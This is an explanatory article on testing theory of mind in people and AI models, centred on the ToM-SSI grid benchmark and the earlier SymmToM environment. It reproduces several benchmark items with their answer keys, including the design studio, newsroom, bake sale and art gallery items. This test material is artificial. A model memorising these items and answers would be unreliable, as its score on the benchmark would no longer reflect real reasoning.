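# Testing whether AI models track what other agents know: percept, belief and intention questions under partial observability

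## What does it mean to track what another agent knows?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and to use those states to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 in work on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon applied it to children. AI researchers now test for it in language models, which take in and produce text, and in vision-language models, which also take in images. A typical test item describes or shows several people who each see and hear only part of what happens, and the model has to work out what one of them knows. ToM-SSI, a set of such items that Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling published in 2025, covers what an agent has observed, what it therefore believes and what it will do next. The test designs, and most of the disputes over what a right answer proves,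 come from research with children.

This ability is hard to test because people mostly agree about the world. If a girl and her father both know that the milk is in the fridge, she can predict where he will look from her own knowledge alone. The definition in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) therefore includes the recognition that other people's mental states may differ from one's own and from the actual state of the world. Tests usually create such a difference by giving somebody a false belief, one that no longer matches reality, typically because the person missed a change.

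### The Sally-Anne task

Wimmer and Perner devised the classic false-belief test in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one place in the kitchen and leaves. While he is out, his mother moves it to another place. The child being tested, who has followed the whole story, must point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) restaged the story with two dolls, and their version is now the best known. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she returns.

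Sally will look in the basket. According to *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words*, a child who answers "the box" leaves out Sally's belief and predicts her action from her desire for the marble and the child's own knowledge of where it is.

Wimmer and Perner told each child two stories. According to the paper's abstract, as given in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Wimmer and Perner also checked whether children remembered where the chocolate started out. When four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten this in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains few of their errors. The check matters because a false-belief story also tests state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of where things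 are and who was present as events accumulate. A wrong answer could come from a failure to track the events or a failure to reason about belief.

### Seeing and knowing

To work out what Sally believes, a child first has to work out what Sally saw. Psychologists call this perspective taking and, following John Flavell, divide it into two levels. Moll and Meltzoff (2011), in *How Does It Look*, define level 1 as judging what another person can and cannot see from their position. Moll and Tomasello (2006) describe a well-known test that uses a card with a picture on each side. The child sees a cat on her side and has to judge what the person opposite sees. Children manage level 1 at around two to two and a half years old.

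Level 2 concerns how a thing looks from another person's position. Masangkay and colleagues (1974) laid a picture of a turtle on a table between a child and an adult. Children could say whether the turtle looked right side up or upside down to them, but those under four or five did not understand that the adult saw it the other way up.

The age at which children pass depends a good deal on how they are tested. Moll and Meltzoff suspected that the turtle task demanded too much language, so they replaced it with coloured filters. A 36-month-old child sat in front of two identical white objects, and an adult on the far side saw one of them through a blue filter. The adult asked for the blue or the white one without pointing, and the child had to put an object in a bag. Children chose the filtered object 87% of the time when asked for blue and 17% of the time when asked for white. They were at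 least a year younger than children who usually pass the turtle task. Failing one version of a test is therefore weak evidence that a child or a language model lacks the ability.

Seeing matters here because it leads to knowledge. Pratt and Bryant (1990), among others, found that children of three or four judge that a person who has looked inside a container knows what is in it, and that a person who hasn't looked does not. Children also accept that somebody can learn the contents by being told. In what follows, a percept is anything an agent has seen or heard.

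### Missing something, and knowing that one has missed it

Partial observability means that an agent sees or hears only part of what happens and must infer the rest. People in groups are normally in this position. Suppose four colleagues are on a call about Thursday's meeting and the line drops for one of them, Ruth. While she is gone, the others move the meeting to Friday. If she heard nothing about the change, she still believes the meeting is on Thursday and turns up to an empty room. Now suppose the line dropped just after somebody said, "Thursday won't work, let's make it..." Ruth still hasn't heard the new day, but she knows she missed it, so she will ask.

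In the first case Ruth has a false belief, and in the second she is aware that she doesn't know. An agent with a false belief has no reason to look for information, because the belief feels like knowledge, while an agent who is aware of the gap has good reason to look. Anyone who predicts Ruth's next move only from the fact that she missed something will therefore get one of the two cases wrong. If a colleague has to decide whether to ring her, that decision depends on what the colleague thinks Ruth knows. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what another agent believes or knows.

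Children acquire these distinctions in stages. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, tested 92 children aged three to seven on whether they themselves knew what was in a box. Some saw the object go in, and others saw nothing. In a third, partial condition, the child saw two objects and knew that one of them was going in, but did not see which. Even three-year-olds judged their own knowledge correctly when they had seen everything or nothing, but only children over five could do so in the partial condition. Ruth's second phone call is a partial case, and such cases arise constantly in a group where everybody knows a different part of the story.

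### From percepts to beliefs to actions

The belief-desire-intention framework, which goes back to Michael Bratman's 1987 work, is a standard way for philosophers to connect what people think with what they do. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) gives working definitions of the three states for AI research. Beliefs are what a person judges to be true. Desires motivate a person but do not commit them to anything. Intentions are choices with commitment, and usually involve a concrete action towards a goal. Sally may want her marble and also want to stay outside in the sun; once she decides to fetch the marble, she has an intention.

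Adding percepts turns the framework into a chain in which percepts and prior knowledge give beliefs, and beliefs and desires give intentions. Sally saw the marble go into the basket, did not see it leave, and knows that marbles stay where people put them, so she believes it is in the basket. She wants the marble, so she intends to go to the basket.

The second step depends on both belief and desire, as a continuation of the Maxi story shows. Wimmer and Perner told children that Maxi now wanted either to tell a friend truthfully where the chocolate was or to deceive a rival. His belief is the same in both versions, but his desire differs. Because he is wrong about the location, he will send the friend to the empty place and the rival, by accident, to the chocolate. Children who had answered the first question correctly were also right about this 85% of the time. A test question about what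 an agent will do next therefore has a definite answer only if the story establishes what the agent wants.

An observer can follow the chain forwards to predict what somebody will do, as with Sally and the basket, or backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that could have led to it. Working backwards is harder because many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same action. If Sally walks straight to the box, she may have watched Anne through the window, or she may want something else that is in the box.

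Bayesian theory of mind, developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and others, treats the backwards step as a problem in probability. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, began with goals. They assumed that agents tend to act rationally, taking efficient steps towards what they want given the obstacles around them, and then inverted that assumption to infer the goal from the steps. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, gave the method the name in their title. In symbols, the observer computes

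P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the forward model, which gives the probability that a person with those beliefs and desires would act that way. The second is how plausible that combination of beliefs and desires was before the person acted.

To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose that Sally certainly wants her marble and that the observer puts the chance that she peeked through the window at 20%. If she peeked, she will go to the box with probability 0.95; if she did not, with probability 0.05. When she goes to the box, the weight for peeking is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the weight for not peeking is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Seeing her go there therefore raises the observer's probability that she peeked from 20% to 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%.

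*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the method to beliefs and desires jointly, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added percepts. Their running example is a student looking for lunch on a campus served by three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, with only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck from his door. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene. An observer can infer this only by tracking what the student could see at each point on his walk, since the detour makes no sense if he already knew what was round the corner. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A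 Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in this field.

### When does a right answer count?

A person can answer a question about somebody's mind without thinking about minds. In a 2020 review of the classic tests, *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti concluded that most of them do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state. They hold that a valid test must require participants to distinguish another's mental state from their own ("non-merging"), and that simpler processes must not be enough to pass it. *FANToM* (2023), a conversation-based test of language models, illustrates the second condition with the example that a person can see somebody laugh and report joy using little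 more than visual discrimination.

*The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety on theory of mind* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judge false-belief tasks adequate. The tasks seem to meet the first condition, since Sally's belief and the child's differ by design. Whether they meet the second is less certain. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* takes up the worry that a child might follow a rule that people who see a thing know about it. If the child also assumes that people who do not know will get it wrong, the child will predict that Sally looks in the basket without considering what she believes, because with two containers there is only one wrong place to look. William Fabricius and colleagues press this objection at length in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*. One remedy is to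 add a third container that stays empty throughout. The rule then no longer picks out a single place, but a child who reasons from Sally's belief still chooses the basket.

Both conditions also apply to language models, with some adjustment. A model may not have a point of view of its own to confuse with Sally's. *FANToM* argues that the model is still in the same position as the child who sees everything, because it receives the whole conversation as input and so has information that the absent character lacks. The second condition matters more for models than for children, because their training text contains many versions of the Sally-Anne story, and a model may match a new item to an old one.

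### Multiple choice and chance

Most such tests of models are multiple choice. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical format. Each item has a short scene, a question about it, and four options, with one right answer and at least one wrong answer that closely resembles it. The model must reply with a letter, which the researchers compare with the answer key. Because models sometimes favour a particular position in the list, *CogToM* presents each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and averages the results. For a vision-language model, part or all of the scene can be a picture or video.

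Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 25% for a question with four options and 50% for one with two, as in the colour-filter experiment. A score is hard to interpret without it. On twenty four-option questions, random guessing will get eight or more right about one time in ten, so 40% on such a short test is weak evidence of ability. A model that rules out two silly options and guesses between the other two will average 50% without having understood the scene. Scores below chance are also informative, because guessing does not reliably produce them. Three-year-olds, for example, score below chance on the Sally-Anne question because they consistently choose the box. If a test gives credit only when several answers are all right, the chance level falls quickly. For three independent four-option questions, it is one in 64, or about 1.6%.

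## How do percept, belief and intention questions work in practice?

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) tests the steps from percept to belief to action one at a time. Each scenario places a small group of agents on a grid and describes an event, such as one agent passing on information. The model then answers three questions. In the simplest case, they all concern one target agent: whether she heard the message, what she now thinks she lacks, and what she will do next. SSI stands for "situated social interactions", and the agents are situated because their positions determine what they can hear.

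### The grid and its rules

Three or four agents, labelled A0 to A3, each occupy one cell of a square grid. There are four pieces of information, and each agent starts out knowing some of them. In one scenario, the agents are graphic designers in a studio and the pieces are named Feedback Loop, Color Scheme, Font Choice and Design Concept. The pieces have no content beyond their names, so a designer who has Font Choice can pass it on but can't use it for anything else.

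In ToM-SSI, all the agents can see where the others stand and how they move, and they know what the others knew at the start. They cannot see what anyone learns later. If A1 and A3 talk out of A2's earshot, A2 has to infer what they exchanged from what each had to offer. The only thing an agent can miss is therefore what others say, which makes its situation closer to that of Ruth, whose phone line dropped, than to that of Sally, who left the room.

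A message reaches only the agents in the eight cells around the speaker, diagonals included. Every prompt states this rule. The paper also gives a formula for who can hear whom, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances between listener and speaker and requires the sum to be 1 or 2:

1 ≤ |x_j − x_k| + |y_j − y_k| ≤ 2

This adds four cells, the ones two steps away in a straight line. The eight-cell rule must be the intended one, because it is the rule the models are given and because another task starts with two agents two steps apart and depends on one of them moving close enough to talk.

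By default, an agent wants to learn information she lacks and pass on information that others lack. In some scenarios, the target agent wants to keep information from somebody rather than share it.

Bortoletto and colleagues deliberately kept the world simple. It is a grid with four labelled agents, and nobody mishears, forgets or lies. A realistic scene requires common sense that a model may lack, and vision-language models sometimes describe things that are not there when a picture is complicated. Either weakness could produce a wrong answer that looks like a failure to understand other minds, and the simple grid reduces that risk.

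### Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind

The rules closely follow those of SymmToM, an environment that Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) designed in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn reward. Bortoletto and colleagues cite SymmToM as the inspiration for their grid layouts. Earlier work on machine theory of mind had mostly given agents fixed roles, such as speaker, listener or onlooker. SymmToM is called "symmetric" because every agent can move, speak, listen and watch.

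On each turn, an agent may move one cell and may say one piece of information it knows. It earns a reward for every new piece it hears and for every listener to whom its message is new. The agents' starting knowledge is public, which keeps the task from becoming too hard. Sclar and colleagues summarize the rest of the set-up in their slides as "Perfect vision, imperfect hearing". The hearing range is a square centred on the agent. In all their experiments it is three cells by three, so it covers the same eight neighbours as in ToM-SSI.

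With only the rules above, the agents in SymmToM could crowd into a corner, tell each other everything and have nothing left to do. Sclar and colleagues therefore gave each agent a recharge base, a cell where an agent that has collected every piece of information receives a large reward and forgets all it has learned from others. The other agents then have to remember that it no longer has that knowledge. Bortoletto and colleagues describe no such feature in ToM-SSI, where knowledge only grows and the scene ends after an event or two.

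What does an agent on such a grid have to work out? Sclar and colleagues wrote the bookkeeping into some of their agents explicitly. Each of these agents keeps a table of who knows what, as far as it can tell, and starts it off with the public starting knowledge. It then updates the table every turn according to what happened:

- If the agent itself spoke, everyone within range of it now has that piece.
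- If it heard somebody else speak, it now has the piece, and so does everyone within range of that speaker, including agents on the far side who are nowhere near the listener.
- If two agents stood together out of its hearing, it could see that they had probably talked, but not what they said.

The first two updates are certain. For the third, Sclar and colleagues tried several policies. A conservative agent assumes that no information passed between the two. A greedy agent assumes that each speaker chose the piece of information that the fewest of its listeners knew, since that would earn the most reward. A third agent learns to estimate the probabilities with a small neural network.

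None of these agents did very well. In a setting with three agents, a six-by-six grid and six pieces of information, the five trained systems that were not told what the others knew earned between 18 and 26 points per agent on average. A system whose input included everyone's current knowledge earned about 50, as did a simple hand-written strategy of meeting in the middle and taking turns to speak. Across all settings, the fully informed system earned 127% more than the most basic one, but that gap overstates the value of knowing what others know, because the basic system also had no memory of earlier turns. Adding memory alone raised its reward by about 60%.

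Reward is also an awkward measure of what an agent understands. An agent may stand in the right place for the wrong reason, and when several others are moving and talking at once, it is hard to tell which event the agent was responding to. Sclar and colleagues tried to address this by staging small scenes in which they controlled the other agents. The trained agents generally failed a scene that required remembering what they had heard and another that required inferring what two distant agents had told each other. Yet they succeeded about 75% of the time in a scene meant to require second-order belief, which ought to be harder. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the moving agent in that scene gave them a cue. Unlike these agents, a language model can answer questions, so a researcher can ask it directly what it thinks somebody heard.

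### Three questions about one scene

The percept question is a yes-or-no question about a statement, for example whether A2 learns what A1 communicated. The belief question is multiple choice, usually with the four pieces of information as options. For the intention question, the options are the other agents if the model has to predict whom an agent will approach, and the pieces of information if it has to predict what that agent will say.

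If a researcher asked only the intention question and the model got it wrong, the model might have misread the grid, misjudged what the agent knows, or got both right and misjudged what the agent would do. The percept question serves as a check on the belief question, and the belief question as a check on the intention question. Bortoletto and colleagues hold that a model with a strong theory of mind must answer all three correctly, so their main measure is the PBI score, the share of scenarios in which a model does so.

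When an agent has three others to approach, a random guess is right half the time on the percept question, a quarter of the time on the belief question and a third of the time on the intention question. The chance level of the PBI score is therefore one in 24, or about 4%.

The check is limited because each question is asked in a separate prompt that repeats the whole scene. A model answering the intention question cannot see its earlier answers, so it has to work through the scene again. It can misjudge who heard the message in one prompt and get it right in the next. If a model gets the percept question wrong and the intention question right, the intention answer may be a lucky guess, or the model may have understood the scene the second time.

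ToM-SSI doesn't ask about desires because the prompt states them in a line on the target agent's attitude, so a question about them would test only reading. In the design studio example, this line describes A2 as collaborative, wanting to learn new information and to share what the others don't know. A model needs this line to answer the intention question, just as the Maxi story had to establish whether Maxi wanted to help a friend or mislead a rival. ToM-SSI therefore covers reasoning in only one direction, since a model never has to infer what someone wanted from their behaviour, as people do in the example of the student and the food trucks.

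### The design studio, worked through

The design-studio scenario belongs to a task that the paper calls Cooperative Movement – Single Communication, or CMSC. One agent says one thing, the target agent is close enough to hear it, and the model has to predict whom she will approach. The grid is six cells by six. A1 stands directly above A2, A3 is four cells to A2's left, and A0 is four cells below her. They start with the following knowledge:

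| Agent | Feedback Loop | Color Scheme | Font Choice | Design Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| A2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| A3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Then A1 says "Feedback Loop". The percept question is whether A2 learns what A1 communicated. She does, because she is in a cell next to A1's and did not already have that piece. A0 and A3 are too far away to hear.

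The belief question asks what information A2 believes she is still missing. She started with Color Scheme and Design Concept and has just added Feedback Loop, so the answer is Font Choice.

The intention question asks which designer A2 is most likely to approach. Two of them, A0 and A3, can give her Font Choice, so what she lacks does not settle the matter. But she also wants to share. Bortoletto and colleagues combine the two desires in a utility function, a formula that puts a number on how much an agent gains from each option. For agent j, the utility of approaching agent k is

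U_j(k) = |Î_k − I_j| + |I_j − Î_k|

Here I_j is the set of pieces that j knows, and Î_k is the set that j believes k knows. The minus sign removes from the set on its left everything that is also in the set on its right, and the vertical bars count what is left. The first term is the number of pieces that j can learn from k, and the second is the number that j can share with k. Their sum is the number of pieces that exactly one of the two knows, so the best person for j to approach is the one whose knowledge differs most from j's.

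| If A2 approaches | She can learn | She can share | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Font Choice | Color Scheme, Feedback Loop | 3 |
| A3 | Font Choice | Design Concept | 2 |
| A1 | nothing | Color Scheme | 1 |

The right answer is A0.

The formula depends on what A2 believes the others know, not on what they actually know. The two are the same in this scenario because A2 can see that A0 and A3 were too far away to hear A1. They differ when agents talk where the target agent cannot hear them.

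The prompt includes neither the formula nor the scores. It says that A2 wants to learn and to share, but not how she weighs the two, and the answer does not depend on that weighting. If learning a piece is worth a and sharing one is worth b, then approaching A0 is worth a + 2b, A3 a + b and A1 b, so A0 is the best choice for any positive a and b. Distance does not affect the answer either, since A0 and A3 are both four cells away, and Bortoletto and colleagues designed the tasks so that it never does.

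A2 is a weak option, however, because A1 is already standing next to her, so it makes little sense to say that A1 will approach her. A model that rules out A2 for this reason alone has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two options.

### How a mistake about hearing reaches the answer

Now suppose that a model misreads the grid and concludes that A2 did not hear A1. On this reading A2 still has only Color Scheme and Design Concept, and the sums change:

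| If A2 approaches | She can learn | She can share | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Feedback Loop, Font Choice | Design Concept | 3 |
| A0 | Font Choice | Color Scheme | 2 |
| A1 | Feedback Loop | Color Scheme | 2 |

A3 is now the best choice. The model's reasoning about what A2 wants and what the others could offer her is correct, but its answer is wrong because it made a mistake about what she heard. If a researcher had asked only where A2 would go, this would look like a failure to predict her action.

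The belief question catches the same mistake less reliably. A model that thinks A2 missed the message should conclude that she lacks two pieces, Feedback Loop and Font Choice. Both are options, but the model can choose only one. It may still pick the correct answer, Font Choice, by luck or because the question's wording suggests that only one piece is missing.

Other mistakes produce different patterns of answers. A model that ignores the hearing rule and assumes that everyone on the grid hears everything still answers the percept question correctly, since A2 did hear, and the belief question too. But it gets the intention question right only about half the time, because it has to guess between A0 and A3. It assumes that A0 also heard "Feedback Loop", which would leave A2 just one piece to share with her and tie A0 and A3 at 2. A model that leaves out sharing and counts only what A2 can learn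 also faces a tie, at 1 each.

A cruder rule, that people go to whoever knows the most, gives the answer A3, because A3 starts with three pieces. A model that answers A3 may therefore have misjudged who heard the message, or may never have considered who heard it. Its answer to the percept question helps distinguish these cases, but that question has only two possible answers, so it takes many scenarios to be sure.

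Bortoletto and colleagues consider that their tasks meet both conditions set out by Quesque and Rossetti in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure*. The first is that a test must require keeping one person's mental state apart from another's. The case for this is good, because the prompt gives the model the starting knowledge of all four designers, and the model will go wrong if it confuses A2's with anyone else's. The second condition, that simpler processes must not be enough, is more doubtful for the single-message task. Nobody in the design studio has a false belief. A2 is right about what she is missing, so a model can answer the belief question just by working out who has which piece. It does have to keep separate accounts for several people and update the right ones, which is a real part of following a group conversation, but it does not have to grasp that somebody could be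 wrong.

### Generating 6,000 questions

ToM-SSI contains 6,000 questions, divided equally among five tasks. Each task has 400 scenarios, with three questions per scenario. Four of the tasks vary what the target agent can hear and whether she wants to help. A program writes every scenario from a layout whose answer the designers have already worked out, so nobody has to label the answers afterwards.

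The program starts from a template, a minimal grid that sets the agents' relative positions and what each of them knows. It shuffles the agents' labels, which is why the target agent in the design studio is A2 although the paper's description of the task calls her A0. It then moves the agents up to three cells further apart and rotates the grid by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, mirrors it, or swaps its rows and columns. These changes affect how the grid looks but not who can hear whom. Next it picks a social context, shuffles the names of the four pieces of information, fills in the text and puts the answer options in random order. The shuffling removes cues that a model could exploit, such as the right answer always being A3 or always coming first.

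The 121 social contexts include a restaurant kitchen, a newsroom, a charity bake sale and an art gallery. Bortoletto and colleagues wrote five by hand and gave them as examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which produced the rest. Three people then checked each one. A context supplies only a setting, a word for the agents and four names for the pieces. Cooks who exchange ingredients behave exactly like designers who exchange font choices, so knowing how kitchens work doesn't help a model.

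The wording of the questions varies too. For the percept question in the single-message task, Bortoletto and colleagues list eight versions, of which the published dataset uses two formats. Some ask whether A0 learns what A1 communicated, and others ask whether the two are in adjacent cells. Each version asks either whether a statement is true or whether it is false, and the statement may contain a "not". The right answer is "yes" for four versions and "no" for the other four, so a model gains no advantage by always answering "yes". However, a model can work out whether two agents are in adjacent cells without considering what either agent knows. And to answer whether it is false that A0 does *not* learn something, a model has to resolve a double negative, which it can get wrong even if it has correctly tracked who heard what.

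All this makes the scenarios look more varied than they are. Each task has one template (two of the five share theirs), so the 400 single-message scenarios are essentially the same puzzle with different details. The speaker is always next to the target agent, who always hears the message. The agent she should approach is always in line with the two of them, on the far side of the target agent, while the tempting wrong choice, the agent who knows three pieces, is off to one side. A model could exploit this pattern if it had been trained on the dataset, which is public, but not if it sees the scenarios for the first time, one at a time. Because the puzzle repeats, a model that misunderstands it in one fixed way will tend to make the same mistake throughout, so a very low score on a task may reflect a single repeated error.

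Each scenario has two versions, one for models that read only text and one for models that also take images. The text version shows the grid as a table drawn with keyboard characters, with the agents' labels in their cells, and the image version shows it as a picture. Bortoletto and colleagues have released both the texts and the pictures, with separate programs for testing the two kinds of model. Everything else is written out in both versions, including the rules, the starting knowledge, the target agent's attitude and the event, so the picture adds only the task of seeing where the agents are standing. If the same model does worse with the picture than with the table, the most likely reason is that it has trouble reading positions from an image.

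## What if an agent cannot hear, or wants to withhold information?

In the design studio, A2 stood next to the speaker and wanted to help everyone. ToM-SSI's other four tasks change one or both of these conditions. In three, the target agent is too far away to hear a message and has to work out what it probably was. In two, she wants to keep information from somebody. The grid, the hearing rule and the public starting knowledge stay the same.

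### Two agents talk out of earshot

The Cooperative Movement – Concurrent Communication (CMCC) task has four agents. Two stand side by side and tell each other something. The target agent can see but not hear them, and the model has to predict whom she will approach next.

One item takes place in a newsroom, with A2 as the target agent. The four reporters start out as follows:

| Reporter | Breaking News | Press Release | Eyewitness Account | Photograph |
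|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A3 | yes | no | yes | yes |

A3 says "Photograph" and A1 says "Press Release". The percept question is whether each learns what the other said. Both do, because they are in neighbouring cells. The belief question is what A2 believes A3 and A1 are likely still missing.

A2 has heard neither message, but she knows what both reporters started with, can see that they are close enough to talk, and knows that reporters by default want to share what others lack. The only piece A3 has that A1 lacks is Photograph, and the only piece A1 has that A3 lacks is Press Release. If each shared that piece, both now have all four, so A2 should believe that neither is missing anything. This is a second-order belief because it is about what A3 and A1 know.

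One wrong option gives the reporters' gaps from before the conversation, Press Release for A3 and Photograph for A1. The other two wrong options give A3 a gap she never had. A model that uses only the starting knowledge can rule out those two and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the remaining options. A model that doesn't update the gaps after the conversation will choose the old ones every time and score close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

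A second item, set at a charity bake sale, shows the intention question. A2 again knows everything, and each of the other three bakers lacks one piece of information. A0 and A3 lack Price Tag, and A1 lacks Customer Feedback. A1 and A3 then talk out of A2's hearing. Before they talk, A2 could share one piece with any of the three, so all three have a utility of 1. If she infers that A1 and A3 have filled each other's gaps, their utility drops to 0 and only A0 is worth approaching. A model that ignores the conversation still gives all three a utility of 1 and has no basis for choosing among them.

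A2 does not need to be certain about what she missed. Even if she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the two bakers exchanged the useful pieces, approaching either of them is worth 0.4 on average, less than the 1 she gets from A0. Only an observer who assumes that nothing passed between them, like the conservative agents in SymmToM, would see a tie. Sclar and colleagues also warn about the opposite policy of assuming that speakers always make the most useful choice, because an observer may not know everything the speakers know and so may guess the wrong message. ToM-SSI reduces that risk by making the starting knowledge public and giving each speaker only one useful thing to say.

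### One message, two possibilities

Probabilistic Cooperative Communication (PCC) has three agents, and the target agent, A0, cannot work out exactly what A2 tells A1. The program randomly picks one of the two pieces that A1 lacks, and A2 tells A1 that piece while A0 is too far away to hear. A1 then moves next to A0.

To illustrate with invented starting knowledge, suppose that three cooks are making a sandwich:

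| Cook | Bread | Salad | Tomato | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| A2 | yes | no | yes | yes |

A2 says "Tomato". The percept question is whether A1 learns what A2 said, and the answer is yes. The belief question is what A0 believes A2 said. A0 can reason that a helpful cook would not have said "Bread", because A1 already had it, so A2 must have said "Tomato" or "Meat". She cannot tell which, and either answer counts as right.

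The intention question is what A0 will now say to A1. Bread would be no use, and A0 doesn't have Salad. Tomato and Meat each have a 50% chance of being new to A1, so again both answers count as correct.

A0 knows that she missed something and roughly what it was, like Ruth when the line dropped mid-sentence. She cannot ask A1 what A1 has just heard, because agents in ToM-SSI can only state information, not ask for it. As in the design studio, nobody has a false belief. None of the five tasks requires a model to predict what somebody will do because of a false belief.

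Bortoletto and colleagues also give a formula for what an agent will say. Unlike the formula for movement, it produces a set of suitable pieces, not a number. There are three versions:

- Cooperative towards k: I_j − Î_k
- Obstructive towards k: I_j ∩ Î_k
- Cooperative towards k and obstructive towards l: (I_j − Î_k) ∩ (I_j ∩ Î_l)

As before, I_j is what j knows and Î_k is what j believes k knows. The intersection ∩ contains only the pieces of information in both sets. A cooperative agent therefore says something she knows and believes her listener doesn't, while an obstructive agent says something she knows and believes her listener already knows.

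These sets cannot express "Tomato or Meat". The formula gives the intended answer only if Î_1 contains what A0 is sure A1 knows, namely Bread and Salad. Subtracting those from A0's own knowledge leaves Tomato and Meat. In SymmToM, the agents that estimate probabilities handle this uncertainty more naturally, because they can record that A1 has a 50% chance of knowing each piece.

### The same scene with an unhelpful agent

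Obstructive Communication (OC) uses the same scene, but A0 now wants to keep the others from learning anything new. The percept and belief questions are the same as in PCC. For the intention question, the formula gives {Bread, Tomato, Meat} ∩ {Bread, Salad} = {Bread}, so A0 will mention only Bread, which everybody already knows about.

The question is slightly odd, because someone who wanted to withhold information would normally say nothing. But silence is not among the options, so the model has to find what A0 could say with the least risk of telling A1 something new. That risk is 50% for Tomato, 50% for Meat and zero for Bread.

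### When the model is told more than the agent knows

In all three tasks, the prompt includes exactly what was said. The target agent doesn't know this, so a model should ignore it when reasoning about her. But a model that fails to ignore it will usually still answer correctly.

In the newsroom and at the bake sale, A2's inference about the conversation is correct. A model can therefore answer all three questions by using the two messages in the prompt to update its record of who knows what, without considering what A2 could hear.

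In PCC, a model that wrongly assumes A0 heard "Tomato" will answer that she believes A2 said Tomato. It will then predict that she tells A1 about Meat, since A1 already has Tomato. Both answers count as right. The percept question doesn't reveal the mistake because it is about what A1 heard.

Wrongly assuming that A0 heard the message can make a difference only in OC. A model that does so will think she can harmlessly say either Bread or Tomato, because A1 now knows both. Only Bread counts as right, but the model still has an even chance of choosing it.

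Language models make this kind of mistake. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in 480 short scenes. Each prompt included a fact that the character could not have learned, such as the hiding place of an object that two people discussed out of earshot. Each scene had a twin that differed only in that fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted how often replies mentioned the twin's fact from how often they mentioned the fact in their own scene.

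For speech that the character could not hear, the difference averaged 72 percentage points across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Yet when asked separately whether the character could hear, nine of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always kept to what their character knew, with differences of 9 points or less.

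Zhang's models spoke as a character rather than answering questions about one. But Zhang also had four of the open-weight models choose where their character would search, which is close to an intention question. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made these models 49 to 63 points more likely to choose the new place.

The same method would work for PCC. A researcher could run every scene twice, once with A2 saying "Tomato" and once with A2 saying "Meat". A0 hears neither, so the model's answers about her should not depend on which word A2 said. If they do, the model is using information that she doesn't have. Trying more than one prompt layout would be worthwhile, because Zhang found that Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene information changed.

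### Helping one person and obstructing another

In Mixed Cooperative-Obstructive Communication, or MC, the target agent wants to help one agent and keep information from another. One item takes place at an art gallery, where three artists start out as follows:

| Artist | Material Source | Art Piece Title | Technique Explanation | Inspiration Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
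| A1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A2, the target agent, wants A1 to learn new things but doesn't want A0 to. Nobody speaks, and A0 moves one cell down, next to A1. In the template for this task, A1 then stands between A0 and A2. A0 is two cells from A2, too far to hear her, but A1 could repeat to A0 whatever A2 says.

The percept question is whether A0 and A1 can communicate after the move, and they can. The belief question is what A2 believes A0 is missing, which is Material Source. The intention question is what A2 will say. The formula first finds what A2 knows and A1 lacks:

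{Material Source, Art Piece Title}

It then finds what A2 and A0 both know:

{Art Piece Title, Technique Explanation, Inspiration Story}

The only piece in both sets is Art Piece Title, so that is the right answer. The reasons are easier to see when the options are set side by side:

| If A2 says | Does A1 learn something? | Could A0 learn something from A1? |
|---|---|---|
| Material Source | yes | yes |
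| Art Piece Title | yes | no |
| Technique Explanation | no | no |
| Inspiration Story | no | no |

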